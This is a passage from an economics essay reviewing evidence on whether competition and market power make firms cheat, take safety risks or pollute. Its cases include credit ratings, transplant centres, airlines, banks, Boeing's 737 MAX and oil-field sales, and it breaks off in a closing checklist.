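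Even so, Snyder found no sign that livers had gone to the wrong patients. Competing centres each seem to have pushed their own sickest patients up the list, which largely cancelled out. The main harm was unnecessary intensive care. If only one centre had stopped, it would have avoided some of that care, but its patients would have fallen behind its rivals' patients on the list.

Snyder does not claim to have shown that competition caused the gaming, because other features of areas with several centres may explain why centres there responded more strongly. He cites a similar result for hearts from Dennis Scanlon and colleagues (2004). In areas with more heart centres, the centres listed more of their transplant patients in the most urgent category. The link disappeared after a 1999 rule change made that harder.

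### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

A company that issues bonds pays agencies to rate how likely it is to repay them. The company wants a high rating because that lowers its borrowing costs. Investors want an accurate rating but don't pay for it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until Fitch expanded. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in one large group of transport businesses.

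Becker and Milbourn (*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, 2011) used this unevenness to study how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch's share was 14 points higher, companies' ratings rose as much as if one company in five had moved up a notch, for example from A− to A. When they compared each company with itself over time and allowed for its finances, the effect shrank to one company in nine and the statistical support weakened.

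Ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely as those with investment-grade ratings to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Becker and Milbourn found that company accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which is evidence against the possibility that Fitch grew most where defaults were hard to predict. Its growth also didn't follow industry profits or borrowing. Ratings rose more for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating. They suggest that an agency protects its reputation because it expects to earn money from it for years, and that competition reduces those future earnings. They also consider whether companies were shopping around for favourable ratings.

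In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result. They revisited Fitch's growth in the corporate bond market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to allow for industry differences, so the finding of inflated ratings seems to depend on how researchers control for them.

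The evidence on government debt is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient, so Moody's and S&P did not simply copy whichever rival was growing.

### Taxes, opioids and car emissions

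A firm under competitive pressure can also cut costs by hiding profits from the tax authorities. Hongbin Cai and Qiao Liu (2009), in *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, compared the profits that Chinese industrial firms reported with the profits their sales and costs implied. Reported profits tracked implied profits less closely in more competitive industries, which suggests that firms there hid more. Errors in the implied profits would also weaken this link, so the method works only if those errors are no larger in competitive industries.

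Among carmakers, too, researchers associated fiercer competition with more cheating, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. They measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers. They used more reliable data than laboratory tests, which Volkswagen had rigged with devices that detected when a test was under way.

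The evidence from pharmacies is weaker. Aljoscha Janssen and Xuan Zhang (2023), in *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic*, found that independent American pharmacies dispensed more opioids than chains did, and that dispensing fell after a chain took over an independent. The gap in OxyContin sales narrowed after the manufacturer made the pills harder to abuse, so some of the extra sales had probably gone to non-medical users. But they mainly compared types of owner rather than places with many and few pharmacies. An independent may be less careful because it is competing for customers, or because it has no head office checking its records. The study is a reason to look at ownership, but it can't establish whether having more pharmacies nearby makes a pharmacy less careful.

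### Studies in which competition helped

In 2006, the National Health Service in England began offering patients a choice of hospitals for planned treatment. The government set the price of each treatment, so hospitals had to compete on quality. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals that had many alternatives nearby with those that had few, before and after the reform. Death rates fell more where patients had more choice, and costs did not rise.

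One measure was deaths after heart attacks. Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so a hospital's death rate could not improve just because healthier patients had started choosing it. But hospitals were not competing for these patients either, so if competition lowered the death rate, it must have done so by improving care more generally.

More rivals led to better care in England and appear to have led to more lenient tests in New York, with prices fixed in both cases. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicts both results, because patients want to survive and drivers want to pass. Neither study tests the theory's prediction for firms that can change their prices.

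In *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015), Caroline Flammer studied large cuts in American import tariffs, which exposed manufacturers to more foreign competition. The cuts probably had little to do with the manufacturers' own conduct, so her comparison is more convincing than one between markets that already had different levels of competition. The affected companies became more active in social responsibility than other companies. Flammer thinks they were trying to stand out from foreign rivals. That only works for activities that customers or other supporters can see, so her result may not extend to hidden misconduct.

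Daniel Simon and Jeffrey Prince (2016), in *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases*, linked stronger competition to lower toxic releases from American manufacturing plants. The lower releases may not reflect greater care, because a plant that loses orders to a rival makes less and so may release less. The rival's extra releases also count towards total harm.

*Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes that cost the firm itself money. It covers 4,170 dealers for one American carmaker from 2017 to 2019. The carmaker offered them a choice of bonus contracts, and dealers made the less profitable choice in 20% of cases, at an average cost of $18,453 a year. In comparisons between markets, a one-standard-deviation increase in competition lowered the rate of mistakes by 8% to 20%. Most of the improvement came from dealers changing their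 decisions, not from bad dealers closing.

This does not show that competition makes firms more ethical, since a dealer that pays closer attention to its profits may also notice profitable ways to cheat. But Huffman and colleagues show that competition can change how a firm behaves well before it threatens to put the firm out of business. Even in the most competitive quarter of the sample, dealers still chose wrongly 17% of the time.

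### Who gains and who pays

Who bears the harm can explain many of these differences. If customers gain from misconduct and others are harmed, a firm that refuses to take part may lose customers, and more rivals give those customers more alternatives. If customers are harmed and can see what they are getting, a careless firm loses them. If customers neither gain nor notice, as with tax avoidance, competition can still encourage misconduct by favouring firms with the lowest costs, as in Shleifer's example of child labour.

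| Study | Who gains and who pays | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues, emissions tests | Drivers gain; people who breathe the air pay | Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 points |
| Snyder, liver transplants | A centre's own patients gain; other patients and those funding intensive care pay | Intensive-care use fell about 9 points more in areas with several centres once it stopped helping |
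| Becker and Milbourn, corporate ratings | Borrowers gain; investors pay | Ratings rose and predicted defaults less well as Fitch grew |
| Bae and colleagues, corporate ratings | Same as above | No relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings |
| *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* | Governments gain; investors pay | Ratings rose after Fitch grew and fell after DBRS did |
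| Cai and Liu, Chinese taxes | Firms gain; the public pays | Firms in competitive industries appeared to hide more profit |
| Kellogg Insight, carmakers | Carmakers gain; the public and some buyers pay | More cheating with fiercer competition |
| Janssen and Zhang, opioids | Pharmacies gain; users and their communities pay | Independents dispensed more than chains; not a direct test of competition |
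| Gaynor and colleagues, English hospitals | Patients pay for poor care | Death rates fell more where patients had more choice |
| Flammer, tariff cuts | Customers and the public may gain from better conduct | Social-responsibility activity rose |
| Simon and Prince, toxic releases | Firms gain; neighbours pay | Lower releases with stronger competition |
| Huffman and colleagues, car dealers | The dealer pays for its own mistakes | Fewer mistakes with stronger competition |

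The toxic releases fit this pattern least well. Plants save money by polluting while their neighbours bear the harm, so we would expect competition to increase pollution. Lower output may explain part of the result, or a competitive industry may replace wasteful old equipment sooner.

Opioid customers are hard to classify as willing buyers or victims, because someone with an addiction may seek out a careless pharmacy and suffer most of the harm. Car buyers can be either, since some would happily accept dirtier exhaust for better performance, while others paid for a clean car and didn't get one. Borrowers who misunderstand a loan are victims who can't judge its quality, and in Balzer and Young's model, competition can make their contracts harsher.

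The distinction is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for predicting how a particular firm will behave. It rests on about a dozen studies, which are easier to sort this way once their results are known. The tax and toxic-release studies both involve firms that save money at the public's expense, yet they reach opposite results. Someone judging a new case should check whether customers want the misconduct, whether they can easily switch suppliers, and whether firms have another way to win customers.

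Officials can sometimes stop the misconduct that competition encourages without reducing competition. The 2002 liver reform left the competing centres in place but removed the advantage of putting healthier patients in intensive care. New York's stricter rule for newer cars may have had a similar effect, since an extra rival had almost no effect on those cars' pass rate. Both rules applied to every competitor, so no garage or transplant centre had to lose customers or livers by being the only honest one.

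## Checking whether profitable market power makes firms safer

If competition pushes some firms into misconduct, a firm with few rivals might behave better. Dominant firms have an interest in saying so, because they can then defend their high prices as a safety measure.

Profitable market power could make firms safer for two reasons. Safety costs money now and pays off slowly, so a firm that is short of cash may cut it, while a firm with wide margins can keep spending on it. A firm that expects large profits for years also has more to lose from a disaster that could close it. But a firm with market power has less reason to fear losing customers after an accident, since they may have nowhere else to go. A government may also be lenient with a firm that it can't let fail.

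### When a safeguard is worth its price

Suppose a chemical company can spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 3% to 1%. An explosion would cost the company its licence and all its future profits, which are worth V today. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × V a year, so it pays for itself if V is more than $100 million. If investors value the company at ten times its yearly profit, the safeguard pays for itself when that profit is more than $10 million.

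At a profit of $15 million, V is $150 million, and the company spends $2 million on the safeguard to save $3 million. If new rivals cut its profit to $6 million, V falls to $60 million, the safeguard saves only $1.2 million, and the company drops it. The company could still afford the safeguard, which costs a third of its profit, but it now has too little to lose to justify the expense. Even a company with a V of $150 million will go without the safeguard if it has no money this year and can't borrow any, but its problem is a shortage of cash rather than too little to lose.

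Market power also affects how much of V an explosion would destroy. Call that share s. The company buys the safeguard if

0.02 × s × V > $2 million

A monopolist whose customers can't leave, or whose government would rescue it, might expect to keep half its future profits after an explosion. With s = 0.5 and V = $150 million, the safeguard saves only $1.5 million, so the monopolist drops it. Market power raises V but may lower s, and we need evidence to determine which effect is larger.

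### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. After she adjusted for flight length, experience and the general improvement in safety over time, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The difference is small for a large change in margin, since margins in those years averaged between about −1% and 2%.

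The estimate is only weakly significant. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it probably doesn't just reflect good managers achieving both high profits and few accidents.

Profits seemed to matter most for small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with about 14% to 19% fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect, but accidents are too rare to establish that the two groups differed. They did differ in reports of less serious incidents, which are far more common. Among small airlines, each extra point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. These figures are less reliable than the accident counts because careful airlines may report more of their incidents. Rose suggests that profits may matter less for large airlines' safety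 because they can raise money more easily, or because inspectors leave them less freedom to cut safety spending.

None of this shows that competition makes flying more dangerous. Rose found no increase in accident risk after Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and let them compete on fares and routes.

A later study by Peter Madsen suggests that managers respond more to profit targets than to profits. It covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to Brigham Young University, where he did the research. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal. Perhaps managers are most tempted to cut costs when doing so would just get them to their target. If so, a monopolist whose owners set demanding profit targets would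 face the same temptation.

### Workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt was higher by about 22% of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, so the injuries were probably not causing the debt. But holding more cash made no clear difference to injuries when they compared each workplace with itself over time.

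They then looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25%, where they would normally have paid 35%.
- In the financial crisis, companies whose loans happened to fall due in 2008 struggled to replace them.
- When oil prices rose, oil companies had more money to spend on their other businesses.

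Injuries fell where cash flow improved and rose where it worsened. The estimates imply that a large improvement in cash flow (one standard deviation) would cut the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. The crisis comparison is the least convincing, because injury rates in the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the crisis, and the oil comparison includes only 19 companies. Still, three unrelated events would be unlikely to produce the same pattern by chance.

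*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) adds evidence on how financial pressure affects workers. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, its lenders gain the power to demand cost cuts, and workplace safety gets worse afterwards.

These studies measure financial strain, which is not the same as competition. A company with no rivals can be deep in debt because it borrowed to pay its owners a dividend. A rich company can also underfund one of its plants. BP was one of the world's most profitable companies in 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw mention this explosion, which the US Chemical Safety Board blamed partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

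### Banks

Research on banks tests the link with competition more directly. A bank's *charter value*, the V of the earlier example, is what its future profits are worth to its owners, who lose them if it fails. Bank owners have a particular reason to take risks, because they keep the gains from risky loans while depositors, or the government that insures them, bear much of the loss.

American deposit insurance charged every bank the same rate regardless of risk, yet it ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s, after nearly fifty years. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that banks had avoided gambling because they would lose a valuable charter if they failed, and that competition then reduced the charter's value. Among 85 large banks studied between 1970 and 1986, those with a higher market value relative to their assets held more capital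 and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. But good management could also produce both high market value and low risk, so the comparison does not prove that market power made the banks cautious.

Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz (2000) modelled this idea in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. Banks compete for deposits by offering higher interest, which reduces their profit on each loan and gives them less reason to protect their future. Regulators usually respond by making owners put in more of their own money. This gives owners more to lose today, but it also raises the bank's costs and so reduces its future profits. A ceiling on deposit interest avoids this problem, and in the model, using the two rules together works best.

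John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolo (2005) predicted the opposite by looking at borrowers. A business that pays high interest needs a high return, so it takes more risks. If competition makes loans cheaper, borrowers can choose safer projects, fewer of them default, and banks become safer too.

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses a nineteenth-century law to compare these predictions. Anyone founding a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people had to put up twice as much capital as in a smaller town. The rule was based on census populations and applied only to new banks, so when a town grew just past 6,000, its existing banks gained protection from new competitors while their own obligations stayed the same. The paper compares these banks with those in towns that had stayed just below 6,000.

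Over the next decade, the protected towns gained about 0.25 fewer banks on average, a meaningful difference because most had only one or two. Existing banks there increased their lending by 12 to 15 percentage points less. They were also about 8 points less likely to fail, which supports the charter-value theory. There was no deposit insurance or central bank at the time, so the banks weren't relying on a government rescue.

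Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on “The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth”*, reproduced the failure result from the original data, but the lending result weakened when they removed extreme values. The size of the failure estimate is still hard to take literally. Only 4% of banks in the sample failed, so a drop of 8 percentage points means that banks just below the line must have failed at least twice as often as average. The estimate also uses fewer than 300 observations from towns above the line. In an earlier draft, the drop was about 5 percentage points.

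Farms around the protected towns produced less per head, probably because the safer banks there lent less. Some of the banks' safety may have come from doing less business, which wouldn't help someone who wants a firm to do the same business more carefully.

Results from other periods are mixed. Carlson and colleagues cite one study that found American banking became safer after states let banks open more branches, and another that found the same reforms increased risk. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek (2016) pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability in either direction. The 6,000-person rule provides a better experiment than most of those studies had, but it is a narrow basis for a claim about banks in general, let alone other industries.

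### Reactors sold into competitive markets

From the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold power in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors, before and after their sale, with reactors that were not sold, and found that safety improved. Output also rose.

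The new owners had a reason to avoid problems that would shut down a reactor, because they would then have no power from it to sell. A regulated utility, by contrast, could often recover its costs from captive customers. Hausman argues in a summary of her research, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), that managers who sell into a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents.

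The safety improvement is uncertain. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai examined unplanned emergency shutdowns, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that safety got worse.

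The reactor evidence is limited as a test of competition for two reasons. First, most utilities had owned only one or two reactors, and Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, note that the sales brought substantial consolidation. The new owners may have run reactors well because they had more of them to learn from. Second, a company selling power wants to avoid emergency shutdowns for the sake of its revenue. Precautions against a meltdown that might happen once in ten thousand years do far less for this year's revenue, and neglecting them may not show up in shutdown figures.

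### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, and Boeing earned more than $10 billion in 2018. Two of its new 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The plane had a second sensor, but the software did not compare the two readings.

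Boeing had decades of profits ahead of it, so it had every reason to pay for that comparison. In its 2020 investigation report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described pressure to keep costs down and finish the 737 MAX quickly so that it could compete with Airbus's A320neo. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software.

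Boeing's position also protected it from some of the consequences. Airbus had years of unfilled orders, so airlines that wanted to switch faced a long wait, and most of Boeing's customers stayed. The crisis cost the company roughly $20 billion, but it survived. The committee also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration, which had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work. The agency's managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request. In terms of the earlier example, V was very large, but s was well below 1.

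The case shows that high profits and a valuable future are not enough to make a firm careful. It is not a clean test of market power, though, because two firms can compete fiercely and still both earn large profits. Nobody knows whether a third manufacturer would have made the crashes less likely or only added to the hurry.

### Harm that the firm would not pay for

Suppose the explosion would also do $1 billion of damage to the chemical company's neighbours. The $2 million safeguard then prevents an expected $20 million of damage to them each year. If the company owes them nothing, it still drops the safeguard when its profit falls to $6 million.

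Making the company liable may not be enough. Without liability, an explosion would wipe out its future profits, worth $60 million, but it would keep its land and equipment, worth $30 million. Facing a $1 billion claim, it would lose those too, so the most it can lose is $90 million. The safeguard now reduces its expected loss by $1.8 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

A company earning $15 million a year has $180 million to lose and would buy the safeguard. But if the price rose to $5 million, it would refuse as well, since 2% of $180 million is $3.6 million. Its neighbours would still gain four times the safeguard's price. Higher profits make a firm more careful, but no firm has a financial reason to spend more on protecting others than it expects to save for itself.

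Some harms never threaten the firm that causes them. A cigarette maker does not lose its licence when a smoker dies, so s is close to zero and a larger V adds almost nothing to its caution. Its future profits depend on continuing to sell the product, so the more those profits are worth, the more it has to lose by admitting the harm.

A nuclear accident can do most of its damage to the reactor's owner or to the public. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, point out that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island may have cost the public less than it cost the utility that owned the reactor. At Chernobyl, the damage outside the plant was enormous. American law covers such damage through private insurance and a scheme in which reactor owners insure one another. Dubin and Rothwell calculate that owners would make their reactors safer if premiums depended on each reactor's risk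 instead of being equal.

The same remedy would work for the chemical company if it had to insure the full $1 billion and the insurer could check whether the safeguard was in place. A premium that just covered the expected damage would be $30 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it. Any company that stayed in business would then buy the safeguard, whatever its profits. The company earning $6 million could not afford even the lower premium, and would have to raise its prices or close.

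## Choosing between closing, selling and staying when a harmful business is given up

A company that wants to stop running a harmful business can close it or sell it, and a sale usually brings in more money. If an oil company seals a well for good, other producers replace perhaps a little over half of the lost oil. If it sells the well, the new owner keeps pumping, so the replacement rate R is close to 1 from the first day. The harm then changes only if the buyer runs the well more or less carefully than the seller would have.

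On Prest and colleagues' figures, leaving an average barrel of oil in the ground prevents about 220 kg of emissions, while selling the well to an equally careful buyer prevents none. In both cases, a company that counts its customers' emissions can report a cut of the barrel's full 520 kg.

### Factories sold under pressure

Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. They used the toxic releases that such plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency to compare changes at plants that were sold with changes at plants that were not. They also built an index of the environmental pressure on each company from investors, rating agencies, politicians and the public. When the index rose by one standard deviation, a company became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, while closures and efforts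 to cut pollution rose by only 9% to 31%.

The buyers faced less pressure than the sellers. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to have a rating for environmental and social conduct. But pollution at the sold plants changed no differently than at other plants. The combined pollution of all the buyers' and sellers' plants did not fall either, though it might have if sellers had kept the plants they could clean up.

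Duchin and colleagues interpret this as greenwashing. The sellers' environmental ratings more than doubled on average, and many of the buyers were suppliers or business partners, so the sellers kept access to the plants. But the result also counts against the fear that less scrutinised owners pollute more. In an earlier version of the paper, Duchin and colleagues found that buyers were on average less likely to default than sellers, so companies were not generally selling their plants to firms close to bankruptcy. Perhaps pressure had led the sellers to give up plants but not to run them more carefully, in which case there was no extra care to lose in a sale. Some buyers may also have polluted less than the sellers and others more, which the average would not show.

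Private ownership alone is a poor predictor of higher emissions. In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared greenhouse gas emissions of American companies from 2007 to 2016. Independent private firms emitted less than similar firms listed on the stock market, and firms backed by private equity emitted about as much as listed ones.

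Large emitters elsewhere also prefer selling to closing. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Berg, Ma and Streitz (2024) estimate that sales after the 2015 Paris climate agreement moved 369 million tonnes of emissions to new owners, mainly from European companies to the rest of the world. This figure measures emissions that changed owner, not an increase in emissions. In a 2023 version, Berg and colleagues found that large emitters had cut their emissions by 11% to 15% relative to less prominent companies, mostly through such sales, with no increase in other ways of reducing emissions.

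### Oil wells and the clean-up bill

Oil and gas fields are often sold, and campaigners worry that the fields end up with careless operators. *Transferred Emissions* (Malek, Baxter and colleagues, 2022), a report for the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, counted deals from 2017 to 2021. In 155 of them, worth $86.4 billion, a company with a net-zero target sold to one without. About half as many deals went the other way, but most were between companies with no climate commitments. The report classified companies by the pledges they had made by early 2022, even for deals as old as 2017, and a pledge is only a rough guide to how a company runs a field.

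They then looked at three sales, which they chose to show that emissions can rise after a sale. They do not claim these cases are typical. In one, Oasis Petroleum sold its wells in a Texas oil basin to Percussion Petroleum in March 2021. The heading on this case attributes much higher flaring (burning off unwanted gas) to the sale, but the data show that flaring stayed about the same. Oasis had already been flaring 11.7% of its gas there, against 1.5% for the basin as a whole. Over the next six months the basin's rate fell by 38%, while Percussion's did not fall. Oasis might have cut its flaring if it had kept the wells, but given its record there, it may well not have.

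Another case concerns the cost of plugging dead wells, which owners have to do to stop them leaking methane and polluting groundwater. Apache had been plugging 169 wells a year in the region when it sold about 2,100 to a small company, Slant, in 2021. Of these, 859 were inactive. Slant had plugged two by the time *Transferred Emissions* appeared, and at its usual pace it would need over 120 years to finish.

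A seller that takes the highest offer may end up choosing a buyer who won't pay for the cleanup. Suppose an old oil or gas field will earn $30 million more before it runs dry, then cost $50 million to clean up. A buyer who means to do the work would want $20 million from the seller to take the field. A buyer who expects to go bankrupt before the bill arrives could offer almost $30 million.

Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, looked for this problem among hundreds of thousands of wells in four American states between 1992 and 2023. Wells that changed hands kept producing similar amounts, as expected when R is near 1. But five years after a transfer, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than those that had stayed with their owners, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life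 Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

The gap was about 9 points between wells that went from a large firm to a small one and wells that a large firm kept. Wells that small firms had owned all along were about 4 points behind, so small firms' general habits explain less than half of the 9 points. Large firms may be selling the wells that are most expensive to plug, or selling to the small firms least likely to plug them.

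A government can protect itself by making owners set aside money for cleanup in advance, but the sums are often tiny. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a group that campaigns against wasteful federal spending, cites an official finding that bonds for wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2019. Cleaning up a well cost $71,000 on average. The federal government has since raised the minimum bonds but now proposes to return them to 1950s and 1960s levels. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells in Texas have no owner left to pay for cleanup.

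Texas had some success with a stricter rule that, from 2001, required drillers to buy insurance for damage their own assets could not cover. Insurers charged more to companies with bad records. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared small drillers, who could previously have escaped such costs through bankruptcy, with large ones. Small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' barely changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The small companies with the worst records left the industry, and most of the production small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better records. So a change of operator can also reduce harm, if careless buyers have to pay for their risks.

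### Talisman leaves Sudan

Talisman Energy, an oil company from Calgary, acquired a quarter of Sudan's main oil project in 1998. The state oil companies of China, Malaysia and Sudan held the rest. Sudan was at war, and government troops and allied militias were driving villagers away from the oilfields. The Canadian government sent John Harker to investigate, and he reported in January 2000 that oil was making the war worse and that military aircraft had used the project's airstrip. Talisman argued that it could do more good by staying. It adopted a code of ethics, paid for clinics and water wells, and published reports on its conduct.

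Pressure on Talisman continued as some investors sold their shares and a group of Sudanese churches and villagers sued the company in New York. In 2001 the US House of Representatives voted to bar oil companies working in Sudan from American stock exchanges. The measure never became law, but in October 2002 Talisman agreed to sell its Sudanese stake to the overseas arm of ONGC, India's state oil company, for about C$1.2 billion. Talisman's chief executive, Jim Buckee, said the controversy was holding down the share price. The sale closed in March 2003.

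The project continued without interruption. Talisman could not have closed it, since it owned only a quarter of it. But Canadian churches and pension funds could put pressure on Talisman, and they had no comparable influence over a company owned by the Indian state.

It is hard to say whether the sale made life better or worse near the oilfields. The government and the rebels agreed a truce in the same month as the sale and a full peace in January 2005, so ONGC would not deserve credit if the oil region became calmer. It is also unclear how much Talisman's presence had protected anyone, because Harker described abuses committed while it was there. The lawsuit continued after the sale, and an American appeals court rejected it in 2009 because the claimants had not shown that Talisman intended to help the government commit abuses. This test of intent is close to Kutz's account of complicity.

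### Shell sells its onshore business in Nigeria

Shell had pumped oil in the Niger Delta since the 1950s, and spills had ruined farmland and fishing creeks. Shell blames most of the recent spills on theft and sabotage. In January 2024 it agreed to sell its onshore subsidiary to Renaissance, a group of four Nigerian companies and one international company, for $1.3 billion plus up to $1.1 billion in further payments. The subsidiary owned 30% of a joint venture and operated it for the other partners, mainly the Nigerian state. Nigeria's regulator rejected the deal in October 2024, but the government approved it two months later. The sale closed in March 2025, and Shell kept its offshore fields.

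Shell sold the whole subsidiary, so experienced staff stayed with the pipelines they knew. It also offered loans of up to $2.5 billion, partly to pay for restoration and for dismantling old equipment. SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of multinational companies, argued in *Selling Out Nigeria* (2024) that Shell should first have cleaned up the pollution it was leaving behind. In 2011 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that restoring Ogoniland, one part of the Niger Delta, could take 25 to 30 years.

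Within a week of Shell's sale of its Nigerian subsidiary to Renaissance, fire broke out on one of the main pipelines, and officials suspected sabotage. Renaissance has since reported higher output. The sale has not freed Shell from the dispute over old spills, because in June 2025 a High Court judge in London allowed two Nigerian communities to continue their claims against Shell and its former subsidiary.

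This evidence doesn't show whether Renaissance is more careful than Shell was. A pipeline fire in the first week is weak evidence about the new owner, since Shell's pipelines suffered the same kind of attacks. A fair test would compare the change in spills and flaring per barrel after the sale with the change over the same period at Nigerian fields that kept their owners.

Satellite data on an earlier sale offer part of such a test. Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold their share of the Umuechem field to a Nigerian company in January 2021. Malek and colleagues report almost no routine flaring there from 2013 until the sale, and about 4.1 million cubic feet a week afterwards. The buyer planned to triple production, which may explain some of the extra gas but not the decision to burn it. This is the clearest of their three cases, but it involves only one field and one buyer, and Renaissance may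 do better.

### When banks stop lending

Similarly, a bank that refuses to lend to coal companies reduces coal use only if they can't borrow as cheaply elsewhere. Many economists expected the companies to find such loans easily.

Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that banks' coal policies did reduce coal companies' borrowing. They scored the strength of each bank's policy, then measured how heavily each coal company had relied on those banks between 2009 and 2013, before most of the policies existed. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure to the policies borrowed about 20% less each year than similar companies in the same country. They did not visibly make up the gap by finding new banks or issuing shares. After 2015, the same increase in exposure made a coal power plant 41% more likely to retire in a given year.

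The working version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies had avoided about one gigaton of emissions. That figure left out emissions from the power stations that replaced the coal plants, and the paper suggested halving it to allow for them. The published version puts the reduction in emissions from energy production at 0.62 gigatons.

Some other lending bans have achieved nothing. Green and Vallee cite one study of banks that promised to stop financing mountaintop coal mining but apparently kept lending to the companies involved. In another study, the US Justice Department pressed some banks to drop certain businesses, which then found new banks. In the coal case behind the 41% figure, the banks that adopted policies had been providing 60% of the industry's debt. A single bank that leaves while the rest stay should expect its customers to replace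 most of the money. Its refusal has more effect once many other banks have left, so a bank can't use the 41% figure to predict what its own policy would achieve.

Expensive capital can also make a company dirtier. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, find that heavy polluters become substantially dirtier when their financing costs rise, while cheaper financing barely changes companies that are already clean. Suppose a cleaner furnace costs $10 million and saves $1.2 million a year indefinitely. Those savings are worth $15 million to a company that pays 8% for capital. If the company pays 15%, they are worth only $8 million, so it keeps the old furnace.

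Hartzmark and Shue also object to ranking companies by percentage cuts in emissions. A steelmaker that emits 10 million tonnes and reduces that by 2% cuts 200,000 tonnes. An insurer that halves its 50,000 tonnes cuts only 25,000 but ranks far higher.

These findings seem to conflict, since Green and Vallee found that emissions also fell at the coal plants that stayed open. One likely reason is that a coal plant has few cheap ways to become much cleaner. More expensive capital therefore mainly affects how much it runs and how soon it closes, whereas a steelmaker or chemical company has more upgrades it could cancel. The case for a lending ban is strongest when most competing lenders will join and the product can't be made much safer. Otherwise, it may be better to keep lending on condition that the borrower spends the money on cleaner equipment.

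### How to choose

1. Check whether the company can close the business at all. A sole owner usually can. A minority partner like Talisman can't, and if the state would give the licence to someone else, R is close to 1 after a closure too.

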